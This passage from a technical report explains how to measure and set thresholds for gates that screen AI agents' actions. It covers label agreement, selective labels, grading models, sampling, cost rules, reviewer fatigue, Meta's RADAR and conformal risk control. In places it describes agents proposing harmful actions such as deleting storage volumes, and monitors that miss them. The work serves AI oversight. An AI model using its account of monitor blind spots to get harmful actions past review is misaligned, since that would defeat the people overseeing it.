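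Experts still disagree on some labels. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators labelled each of 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128 (80%). *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports higher agreement on a narrower question, the risk of an agent's tool calls. When people rated these calls more than once on a scale from 0 to 3, the ratings matched exactly 91.5% of the time.

Raw agreement says little when harm is rare. Two reviewers who each picked 55 of the 20,000 actions at random would agree on 99.5% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

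$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is about 0 for the two random reviewers and 1 for perfect agreement. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reports a kappa of 0.52 on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, but the reviewers were three personas played by a language model. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. This is weak evidence about people, though it shows how far labels can depend on the labeller's tolerance for risk. A written definition of harm, with a second reviewer for every action that anyone marks as harmful, would reduce this dependence.

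### Actions whose outcome nobody saw

If an engineer refused an action, it never ran, so a later reviewer can't see what it would have done. This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a detained one would have. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients receive the definitive examination.

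Dropping the refused actions from the test set doesn't solve this. If the engineers had refused 20 of the 55 harmful actions, and those 20 had all scored 0.5 or more, the gate would catch 16 of the remaining 35 and its recall would appear to be 46%. If they had instead refused the 19 harmful actions that scored below 0.5, its recall would appear to be 100%. A longer log of the same kind wouldn't reveal the true recall. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that error measures that depend on the missing outcomes cannot be determined without further assumptions.

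A standard correction gives extra weight to the observed cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail here. If engineers always refuse to delete a production database, for example, the log contains no permitted deletion to reweight. The paper proposes using cases on which experts decide consistently. This could work for such refusals, but it is dangerous for approvals because people who approve everything also decide consistently.

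Experts can also estimate what would have happened when the outcome could not be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose recovery could not be observed because of earlier treatment decisions, and evaluates these uncertain cases separately from those with known outcomes.

For many agent actions, a company can run the refused command in a copy of the environment instead of guessing what it would have done. Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that does this for every shell command. It takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command there without outside network access, and writes a short report of the files changed, credentials read and connections attempted. If the command is unacceptable, Caper restores the snapshot. A reviewer can learn much more from this report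 than from the command alone, although the copy has the same gaps here as in a dry run.

### How well grading models agree with people

A grading model is cheap enough to label every recorded action. At the prices in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026), 20,000 judgements would cost roughly $4 to $300, depending on the model.

In published tests, grading models often agree closely with people. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), the grading model matched an expert on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs by phone-operating agents. *DailySafe* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety labels on 269 of 300 multi-turn interactions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* gives a more useful comparison because it also measured how often annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5.4 matched individual annotators 78.1% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other.

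A grader can agree with the reference labels on most runs and still miss nearly all the harmful ones. Wang and Gao tested five models on 5,219 labelled agent runs from four collections. On one collection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly labelled 93% of the runs for which it gave a valid answer, but it found only 11% of the harmful ones. Across models and collections, recall (the share of harmful runs found) ranged from 11% to 99%. Wang and Gao had revised the reference labels for two of the collections, including the one in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro example, so the exact figures depend partly on their judgement.

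Some graders label too many harmless actions as harmful. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught 95% to 100% of the cases that a human annotator had marked as harmful, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct. On responses by agents without memory, it wrongly marked 35 of 772 safe cases (4.5%) as unsafe. At that rate, it would label about 900 of the infrastructure agent's harmless actions as harmful, far more than the 55 actions that were actually harmful.

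A model's reliability as a grader also depends on what it is judging. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared grading models with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 coding-agent cases. The models agreed well with people on file reads and damage to the environment, but did poorly at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. Similarly, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its own gate, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It therefore seems sensible to have a model judge what an action does and people judge whether the user authorised it.

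The grader should also differ from the gate's checker. If both overlooked the same 19 harmful actions, the gate would appear to have caught 36 out of 36.

### Invented harmful cases

Real harmful actions are scarce. Anthropic collected only 52 for its test set, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous situations.

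A good way to invent cases is to write them in pairs. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a protected file. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code in the tool. Blocking the twin is always a false alarm, so a gate can't score well just by blocking anything that looks suspicious. The infrastructure company could write a similar pair around a request to delete a storage volume that is unused in one version and holds a live database in the other.

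Whoever writes an invented case can still misjudge its severity. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer allowed some supposedly dangerous actions mainly because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A more fundamental limit is that the company chooses how many cases to invent and how subtle to make them. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate the base rate, and recall measured on them applies to real harmful actions only if the invented ones resemble them. Invented cases are most useful for harms that are missing from the log, and the company should report results on them separately.

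### How many labels to collect

In the example, engineers judged all 20,000 actions and labelled 55 as harmful. A company that can label only 1,600 actions would find about four harmful ones in a random sample. It can do better with stratified sampling, which divides the actions into groups and samples some more heavily than others.

Suppose the company labels all 600 actions that scored 0.5 or more and finds 36 harmful. It then labels 1,000 of the other 19,400, chosen at random, and finds one. Each action in this random sample represents 19.4 actions, so the company estimates that the gate missed about 19 harmful actions:

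$$\text{recall} = \frac{36}{36 + 19.4} = 65\%$$

The estimate is right only by luck. With 19 harmful actions among 19,400, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 37% of the time, and the company would conclude that the gate catches every harmful action. The sample would contain two 18% of the time, and the estimated recall would be 48%. The exact 95% interval for one harmful action in a sample of 1,000 runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, or about 0.5 to 108 missed actions, so the recall could be anywhere from 25% to 99%. Wrongly labelling one harmless action in the sample as harmful would also lower the estimate from 65% to 48%.

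More random labels help, but slowly. The table assumes that the reviewers keep finding one harmful action per thousand.

| Low-scoring actions labelled | Harmful actions found | 95% interval for missed actions | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 to 108 | 25% to 99% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2.3 to 70 | 34% to 94% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 5.3 to 50 | 42% to 87% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 8.4 to 38 | 49% to 81% |

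The intervals in the lower rows are slightly too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how much of the log the company has already labelled. Even so, going from 1,000 to 8,000 labels takes another 117 hours at one minute per label and leaves a range of about 30 percentage points.

It is usually better to spend the labels where harm is more likely. For a fixed total, the most precise estimate comes from making the sample in each group $h$ proportional to

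$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of actions in the group and $p_h$ the share that are harmful. Suppose 15 of the 19 missed actions are among 1,400 that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other four are among 18,000 that scored lower. The formula assigns about 350 of the 1,000 labels to the smaller group, although it contains only 7% of the low-scoring actions. The standard error of the estimated number of missed actions falls from 19 to 13, which would otherwise take more than twice as many random labels. The company has to guess the shares beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot.

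The company can group actions by something other than the gate's own score, which is a poor guide to the harm the gate misses. It could separate irreversible actions from the rest, or run a grading model over all 19,400 low-scoring actions and have engineers check whatever it flags. A grader with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would flag about 900 actions, including 18 of the 19 harmful ones. Checking these would take less work than labelling 1,000 random actions, which would turn up about one harmful action. But if the grader's recall were only 11%, as in Wang and Gao's worst cases, it would find about two. To estimate the recall, the company still needs to label a random sample of the actions that the grader didn't flag.

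## Deciding how strict the gate should be

Once the infrastructure company has labelled its actions, it can calculate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Which pair of rates it should accept depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, how many alarms its engineers can review, and which harms would be irreversible.

### The cost of a needless block and the cost of harm

Let $F$ be the cost of a needless block, such as an engineer's time and the delay to the work, and $H$ the cost of a harmful action that runs. If an action has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it costs $(1-p)F$ on average and allowing it costs $pH$. Blocking is cheaper when $pH$ is larger than $(1-p)F$, which rearranges to

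$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If a needless block costs 5 dollars and a harm costs 500, the gate should stop actions whose chance of harm is above 5/505, or about 1%. It should therefore stop the actions that scored 0.5 or more, of which 6% were harmful, and pass the other 19,400, of which about 0.1% were harmful. If a harm costs 10,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the low-scoring actions, taken as one group, need review too.

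But treating them as one group is crude. Suppose again that 15 of the 19 missed actions are among the 1,400 that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other four are among the 18,000 that scored lower. The harm rates are then 1.07% and 0.022%. The table gives the total cost in dollars over four weeks, assuming that everything the gate stops stays stopped.

| Policy | If a harm costs 500 | If a harm costs 10,000 |
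|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 27,500 | 550,000 |
| Stop scores of 0.5 or more | 12,320 | 192,820 |
| Stop scores of 0.3 or more | 11,745 | 49,745 |
| Stop everything | 99,725 | 99,725 |

A threshold of 0.3 is the cheapest of these in both columns. At 500 dollars per harm, 0.5 is almost as cheap, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. At 10,000 dollars per harm, choosing 0.5 instead of 0.3 costs over 140,000 dollars more a month. Stopping the 18,000 lowest-scoring actions as well would save money only if a harm cost more than about 22,500 dollars. That figure is uncertain because it is based on only four harmful actions among them in four weeks, which is compatible with a long-run average of about ten. At that rate, stopping them would save money even at 10,000 dollars per harm.

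The company should therefore look at the harm rate among actions that score close to the threshold, because the average for all actions above or below it can be badly misleading.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule requires a calibrated probability, meaning that about 1% of the actions given a probability of 1% are harmful. The infrastructure classifier's scores are far from calibrated, since only 6% of the actions scoring 0.5 or more were harmful. If the engineers calculated a cutoff probability of 1% and entered 0.01 as the threshold, the gate would probably stop most of the agent's work. They need the score around which 1% of actions are harmful, and they can only find it from labelled actions. In this example, it is between 0.3 and 0.5.

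*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a version of the rule for a model that must act on its own prediction or ask a person. The paper proves that a single threshold minimises the expected cost if the model's probabilities are calibrated, and that the cost rises with the size of any systematic bias. It assumes the person's time costs the same whether or not the prediction was wrong, so the model should ask when its chance of error exceeds the labour cost divided by the error cost. With a labour cost of $5 and an error cost of $500, the threshold is 1% instead of 0.99%.

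They then tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high. The models also differed greatly in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when its predictions were 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so when its predictions were 91% accurate.

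When a gate's threshold is the wording of an instruction, a developer might hope to set it by stating in the prompt how bad each outcome is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, so a model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time with this instruction and 62.0% without it. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% at a higher reasoning setting. These were mostly small models judging their own forecasts, and a large model that checks another agent's actions may do better. But a developer can't assume that a checker told to treat harm as 100 times worse than delay will block an action whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

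The study also trained Qwen3.5-9B to do the cost calculation step by step. The model then chose correctly almost every time, as long as the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic is therefore easy to teach, but the model still needs to be given a reliable probability.

### How many alarms people can review

With a threshold of 0.5, the gate raises 600 flags in four weeks, or 150 a week. If the engineers can only handle 50 a week, the company has to flag only the top 1% of actions by score. Setting the threshold this way requires a classifier that ranks riskier actions higher, but not dollar figures or calibrated probabilities.

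The drawback of a limit on alarms is that it doesn't depend on how much harm gets through. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring actions include 20 harmful ones. The gate then misses 35 of the 55 harmful actions instead of 19. The 400 actions that no longer get a review are 4% harmful, well above the 1% cut. Reviewing them would cost 1,920 dollars in needless blocks and prevent 8,000 dollars of harm. In that case the company should find more reviewers or let the gate block some of those actions outright. A fixed percentage also stops the same share of actions in a week with few harmful actions as in a week with many.

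Both the cost rule and the limit on alarms assume that the person who receives an escalated action will stop it if it is harmful. If reviewers refuse only a share $q$ of the harmful actions, the cut rises to $F/(F+qH)$. If reviewers performed like Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the planted commands, and each harm cost 500 dollars, the cut would be 6.8%. Only 6% of the flagged actions are harmful, so even those would not be worth escalating. The company would do better to block them outright or improve the reviews.

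*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability in a rule for an agent that can pass its task to a more senior one. At the last step, the junior agent should escalate if its probability of being right is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $q$ is the senior's reliability, $\gamma$ the cost of asking and $L$ the loss from an error. If asking costs 1% of an error, a junior agent with an infallible senior should escalate whenever it is less than 99% sure. With a senior who is right 95% of the time, it should escalate only when it is less than 94% sure.

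Reviewers may also become less reliable as their workload grows. Turan models this by assuming that a reviewer catches everything up to a capacity $C$ and then gets worse with each further review. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Turan applied this to his 125 difficult actions with a capacity of 50. Escalating 72% of the actions let through 22% of the dangerous ones, whereas escalating every action let through 39%. He acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure in people. The direction of the effect is at least consistent with the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

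If the infrastructure engineers tired in the same way, with a capacity of 50 flags a week, they would review 150 flags in random order with an average reliability of about 57%, and would stop about five of the nine harmful actions flagged each week. They would also stop five if they reviewed only the top 50, so reviewing all 150 would triple their work and stop almost no additional harmful actions.

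Turan's results also show how much the two approaches can differ. He assigned a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to the worst misses, and escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss. That calculation assumes the reviewer never tires. About two thirds of his test actions were dangerous, so a company shouldn't expect the same result on ordinary work.

### Separate limits for actions that nobody can undo

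A single value of $H$ can't fit every action, so a company can set a separate limit for each tier of reversibility and reach, meaning how many systems or people an action affects. If a needless block costs 5 dollars in every tier, the infrastructure company might arrive at these limits:

| Tier | Example | Assumed cost of a harm (dollars) | Stop if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
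| Reversible, one system | Restarting a test server | 50 | 9% |
| Reversible with effort, live systems | Changing a live configuration | 500 | 1% |
| Irreversible | Deleting a storage volume | 50,000 | 0.01% |

The company couldn't confirm that a score meets the lowest limit. To be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 similar deletions with no harmful ones, which is more than the agent's entire output in four weeks. The sensible course is to send every volume deletion to a person, whatever its score, and to use scores in the other tiers. The company could also cap the allowed-harm rate in those tiers, and some statistical methods can guarantee such a cap under certain assumptions.

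Tiers only work if the gate can identify an action's tier before the action runs. The size of an action is a poor guide. *Review is the bottleneck now*, the software company Rewind's account of letting AI approve code changes, gives two examples. A 12-line change that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take the service down, while a 3,000-line change that regenerates a client program from an updated specification carries almost no risk. Rewind had a person go through every code repository involved and decide which paths the AI may never approve changes to.

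Splitting actions into tiers also leaves less evidence for each tier. The infrastructure company has 55 harmful actions in total, and perhaps three or four of them were irreversible. It can't estimate a miss rate from so few, which is another reason to set the rule for irreversible actions by judgement.

### How Meta loosened a threshold

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a company loosening a threshold after observing outcomes. It describes RADAR, a system that can merge code changes, many of them written by AI, without a human reviewer. Each AI-written change must pass a set of fixed rules, a risk-score cutoff and a review by a language model. The model's confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10, and its review must find no sign of risk. A change that fails any stage goes to a person.

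The score, called the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change), predicts whether a change will cause a production incident. According to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned a Llama model to label a code change 0 or 1, and computes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to those two labels.

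RADAR's cuts use the rank of the score. P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk qualify, so a higher number is a looser cut. The ranking doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but a P20 cut fixes the share of changes that qualify and places no limit on the harm they do. Meta uses different cuts for different sources:

- P5 by default for changes written by people
- P20 by default for AI agents and other bots
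- P50 for sources on an approved list with a good safety record

The approved sources are runbooks, which are preset prompts for getting Meta's coding agent to make a particular kind of change, such as removing dead code. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts (merged changes later undone), few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta also limits each runbook's daily output, allowing up to 2,000 changes for the most trusted, and can permanently bar a runbook that has caused an incident. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one part has loosened the score cutoff for bots so far that it effectively relies on the language model's review.

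The 60-day record is a good way to use observed behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because people review a runbook's changes before it qualifies. A record without incidents therefore partly reflects reviewers catching the bad changes. The condition on rejections helps correct for this. The minimum number of changes matters too, because a runbook with no incidents in 300 changes could still have a true incident rate of 1%.

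Adams and colleagues also studied what happened when Meta moved a cut from P25 to P50. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. They do not give the approval rate before the move, so the size of the gain is unknown. Across all 535,000 changes RADAR had reviewed, the revert rate was one third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser cut let more changes through without making production less safe.

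The evidence does not support that conclusion. The two safety figures cover the whole rollout, without separating the periods before and after the move. The researchers report no statistical test of the move, and they acknowledge that changes to RADAR's models or rules around the same time may have affected the results.

### Why a low incident rate doesn't show that a cut is safe

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause an incident in the first place. Let $a$ be the incident rate among these low-risk changes with automatic approval, $h$ the rate the same changes would have had with human review, and $g$ the rate among all other changes. Then

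$$\frac{a}{g} = \frac{a}{h} \times \frac{h}{g}$$

Meta reports the ratio on the left, one fiftieth. To know whether automatic approval is safe, it needs $a/h$, the effect of removing the human reviewer, but the reported ratio also includes $h/g$, the effect of selecting low-risk changes. A ratio of one fiftieth could therefore mean that automatic approval doubled the number of incidents, if selection alone would give one hundredth, or halved it, if selection alone would give one twenty-fifth.

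An overall incident rate can also hide how risky the changes admitted by a looser cut are. Suppose the safest quarter of changes cause one incident per 100,000, the next quarter nine, and the rest 250. Moving the cut from P25 to P50 would raise the rate among qualifying changes from one to five per 100,000. That is still one fiftieth of the rate among the remaining changes, even though the newly admitted changes are nine times as risky as those that already qualified. Readers could judge the move only if Meta published the incident rate for changes between P25 and P50.

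Experts at Meta examined every incident from the RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them (the footnote is awkwardly worded). This is the best evidence in the paper that automatic approval did no damage, but it relies on the company's own experts judging its system in hindsight.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. Meta could randomly select half of the changes between P25 and P50 for human review and let RADAR handle the rest. Meta already runs similar trials, including one in which Paraspatki and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra reviewer to a randomly chosen group of them, with a warning if the author tried to merge without approval. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk cut rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. However, the trial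 measured the effect on the risk score, not on incidents.

Incidents are so rare that a trial counting them would have to be very large. If one change in 10,000 caused an incident, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could run such a trial. For the infrastructure agent, which proposes 700 actions a day, the trial would take almost two years even if it included every action.

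Counting all outages, instead of only those from approved changes, avoids the selection problem. Meta used to freeze parts of its code over the holidays, but now uses the risk score to let safer changes through. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that the score held back only 16% of changes in the winter freeze of 2023. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%, though much else may have changed between the two winters. Meta also describes a partner event in 2024 during which over 10,000 changes went in "with minimal production impact", but gives no count of incidents.

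Meta's procedure still seems sensible. It starts with a strict threshold, loosens it separately for each source and limits how much any source can do in a day. This works partly because a company can usually recover from a bad code change. Approved changes still go through automated tests and a gradual rollout, people can reject a bot's change during a delay before it merges, and engineers can revert it later. These safeguards let a company learn from its mistakes, which it can't do with an agent that deletes storage volumes.

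### How Amazon Prime Video chose its cut

Amazon's Prime Video chose a threshold using labelled past code changes, before any live use. The service freezes all code changes during major live sports, and *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, by Kurup, Suh and colleagues, describes a classifier built to find the changes that could safely go ahead. The researchers used 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. The system is meant to send risky changes to a person, so they say they favour recall, because missing a risky change is worse than reviewing a safe one. They tried nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.2.

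However, they chose the cut that maximised the F1 score, which gives recall no extra weight. F1 is one case of a more general measure:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C}{(1+\beta^2)\,C + \beta^2 M + A}$$

Here $C$ is the number of risky changes caught, $M$ the number missed and $A$ the number of false alarms. A miss counts the same as a false alarm when $\beta = 1$ and four times as much when $\beta = 2$. GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers lets users adjust $\beta$ to suit their priorities, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026).

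The best Prime Video model had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788. Of 149 risky changes, it caught about 117 and missed 32, with nine false alarms. A team that considers misses worse than false alarms would probably accept more false alarms. A second model caught about six more risky changes but raised about 19 more false alarms. It scores lower on F1 (0.815 against 0.846) but higher on F2 (0.83 against 0.81), so which model looks better also depends on the measure.

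An F1 target implies a relative cost for missed incidents and needless reviews. Flagging one more group of changes raises F1 only if the share of risky changes in that group is more than half the current F1. For the Prime Video model, half the F1 is about 42%. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 42% is right if a missed incident costs only about 1.4 times as much as a needless review. An outage during a football match watched by millions surely costs far more than that. If it cost 100 times as much as a review, the system should flag any change with at least a 1% chance of causing one. Kurup and colleagues rejected a threshold of 0.1 because it gained little recall for a "disproportionate" loss of precision, but they do not state the costs behind this judgement.

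The researchers also tested the model by dividing the changes into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, so it could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. This may make its results look better than they would be in use. They plan to run the model in shadow mode during live events next.

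## Calculating the threshold from the labelled sample

With a threshold of 0.5, the infrastructure company's gate let through 19 harmful actions out of 20,000, an allowed-harm rate of 0.095%. That would meet a limit of 0.1%, but the count is partly due to chance. Another four weeks of the same work could easily bring 12 such actions or 28, so a threshold that barely meets a limit on one sample may well fail to meet it in use. Several statistical methods add a margin for this variation. They differ mainly in how strong a guarantee they provide, and a stronger guarantee requires a stricter gate or more labelled actions.

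The labelled actions used to set the threshold are called the calibration set. All the methods assume that these actions and future ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the sequence. This holds when actions are drawn independently from one unchanging stream of work, but it can fail when a new model is introduced. Some of the methods make the stronger assumption that actions are independent, which may not hold for related actions from a single run.

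### A quantile of the harmless scores

The simplest method uses only harmless actions and limits only the false-alarm rate. The company chooses a target rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores of $n$ harmless actions from lowest to highest, and flags any future action that scores above the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 harmless actions and a target of 1%, this is the 990th smallest score.

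The 999 sorted scores leave 1,000 gaps, including the one below the lowest score and the one above the highest. The next harmless action's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of the gaps lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or slightly less if several actions share a score.

This is the calibration step of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos and Bates stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that the guarantee holds however bad the score is. A classifier with random scores would also raise false alarms on 1% of harmless actions, but would catch only 1% of harmful ones.

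The 1% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. Once it has drawn one and set the threshold, the false-alarm rate has some fixed value that nobody knows. If the scores have no ties, this value follows a known distribution:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n+1-l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 999 actions and a 1% target, the rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, and 95% of samples give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If the company used all 19,945 of its harmless actions, the range would shrink to between 0.86% and 1.14%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes, but their example uses a 10% error rate, for which the result is typically between 8% and 12%. When errors are rarer, 1,000 cases leave much more uncertainty relative to the rate.

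Wrong labels also move this threshold. If the company took its labels from inattentive approvals, two or three of the 999 "harmless" actions would really be harmful. If those actions scored high, they would take two or three of the nine places above the 990th score and push the threshold up. The gate would then raise fewer false alarms than planned and let more harmful actions through.

A false-alarm target doesn't limit how much harm gets through, and neither does a cap on the number of alarms. To limit the miss rate, the company can apply the same method to the scores of harmful actions, counting from the bottom. With 55 harmful actions and a target of 10%, it sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, so four of them get through and the expected miss rate is 5/56, or 8.9%. If four harmful actions scored below 0.3, this threshold is at 0.3 or a little higher. With so few actions, the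 real miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

### Conformal risk control

A company often cares most about the allowed-harm rate, which depends on harmful and harmless actions together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the quantile method to any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. In terms of a gate, let $L_i(t)$ be the loss from action $i$ when the threshold is $t$, and $B$ the largest loss a single action can cause. The company chooses the loosest threshold for which

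$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next action is then at most $\alpha$. For the allowed-harm rate, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and scores below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 4,999 labelled actions and a target of 0.1%, the company can accept up to four misses, because adding one to both counts gives 5/5,000, which is exactly 0.1%. With its 20,000 actions it can accept 19. The threshold of 0.5 therefore passes, but one more miss would make it fail.

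The added $B$ stands in for the loss of the next action, which nobody knows yet. If the company could see that action, it could choose the loosest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ actions is at most $\alpha$. This choice wouldn't depend on the order of the actions. Under exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss equals that average. Since the company can't see the next action, it assumes the worst possible loss. This can only make the threshold stricter, which can't increase the loss.

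The last step fails if a stricter gate can let more harm through. Lowering a score threshold only adds flags, but if reviewers tire, as in Turan's model, the extra alarms may lead them to approve harmful actions they would otherwise have stopped. The guarantee then covers only the harm that the gate flags, not the harm that reviewers prevent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without the condition that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They repair this by replacing each loss at a given threshold with the worst loss at any stricter one, which works well only if the condition nearly holds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers the case where the condition fails.

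The loss can also be a sum of money, which shows why rare disasters are hard to cover. At 500 dollars per harm, the 19 missed actions cost 9,500 dollars. Adding one more loss of 500 dollars and dividing by 20,001 gives 50 cents per action. If a single deleted storage volume could cost 50,000 dollars, the added $B$ alone would come to 2.50 dollars per action. To reduce that to 50 cents, the company would need 99,999 labelled actions without any loss. This is another reason to send every volume deletion to a person and calibrate the threshold on the remaining actions.

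A gate can also meet its average target while failing on every action in one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that meets a 90% target by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Similarly, the 19 misses could include every harmful change to a live configuration. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but each group then needs at least 999 actions. With fewer, 1/(n + 1) is above 0.1% even with no misses, so the only permitted setting is to flag everything in the group.

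Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, aiming to keep the average share of a polyp's pixels that a model misses to at most 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The share missed averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average was therefore within the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

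### Batched and bootstrapped versions

Calibration takes a lot of compute when measuring each loss requires several model calls, and the resulting threshold can vary a good deal from sample to sample. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two variants of conformal risk control to address these problems. Its gate decides whether to release a language model's answer. The loss is the severity of the answer's factual errors if the gate releases it, and zero otherwise. Severity is measured against reference answers during calibration, so in use the gate needs only a score that takes little compute.

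The bootstrapped variant divides the calibration cases into $G$ equal batches and draws $K$ random cases from each batch, with replacement. It then chooses the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{(G+1)K} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \sum_{j=1}^{K} L(Z_j^g, t) + \frac{1}{G+1} \le \alpha$$

where $Z_j^g$ is the $j$-th case drawn from batch $g$ and losses lie between 0 and 1. The other variant takes a randomly weighted average of each batch instead of resampling it. Both keep the expected loss within $\alpha$ if the batches are independent and identically distributed and the cases within each are exchangeable.

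On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, Pang and colleagues found that both variants stayed within the limit and that the weighted one gave the most stable thresholds. They also compared calibrated thresholds with fixed ones on four sets of questions. With a limit of 0.20 and a judge model's grade as the score, factual errors were 46.5% less severe in released answers than in withheld ones. With a fixed threshold on the same grade, the difference was about 9%. A stricter threshold can increase this difference by releasing only the easiest answers, so the larger difference doesn't show on its own that calibration gives a better trade-off.

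Batching has a serious drawback when harm is rare, because the correction is larger, at $1/(G+1)$ instead of $1/(n+1)$. If the infrastructure company grouped its 20,000 actions into 4,000 batches of five, it could accept about 15 misses instead of 19. With 1,000 batches of 20, it could accept none. Batching would also save little, since the company has already stored a score for every action. The variants seem better suited to limits like those Pang and colleagues tested, from 1% to 20%.

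### Bounds that hold with 95% confidence

A company may want assurance about the particular threshold it has chosen, not about the average over thresholds it might have chosen. It can ask how surprising its data would be if the gate were too loose. If the true allowed-harm rate were $\alpha$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer misses among $n$ independent actions would be

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

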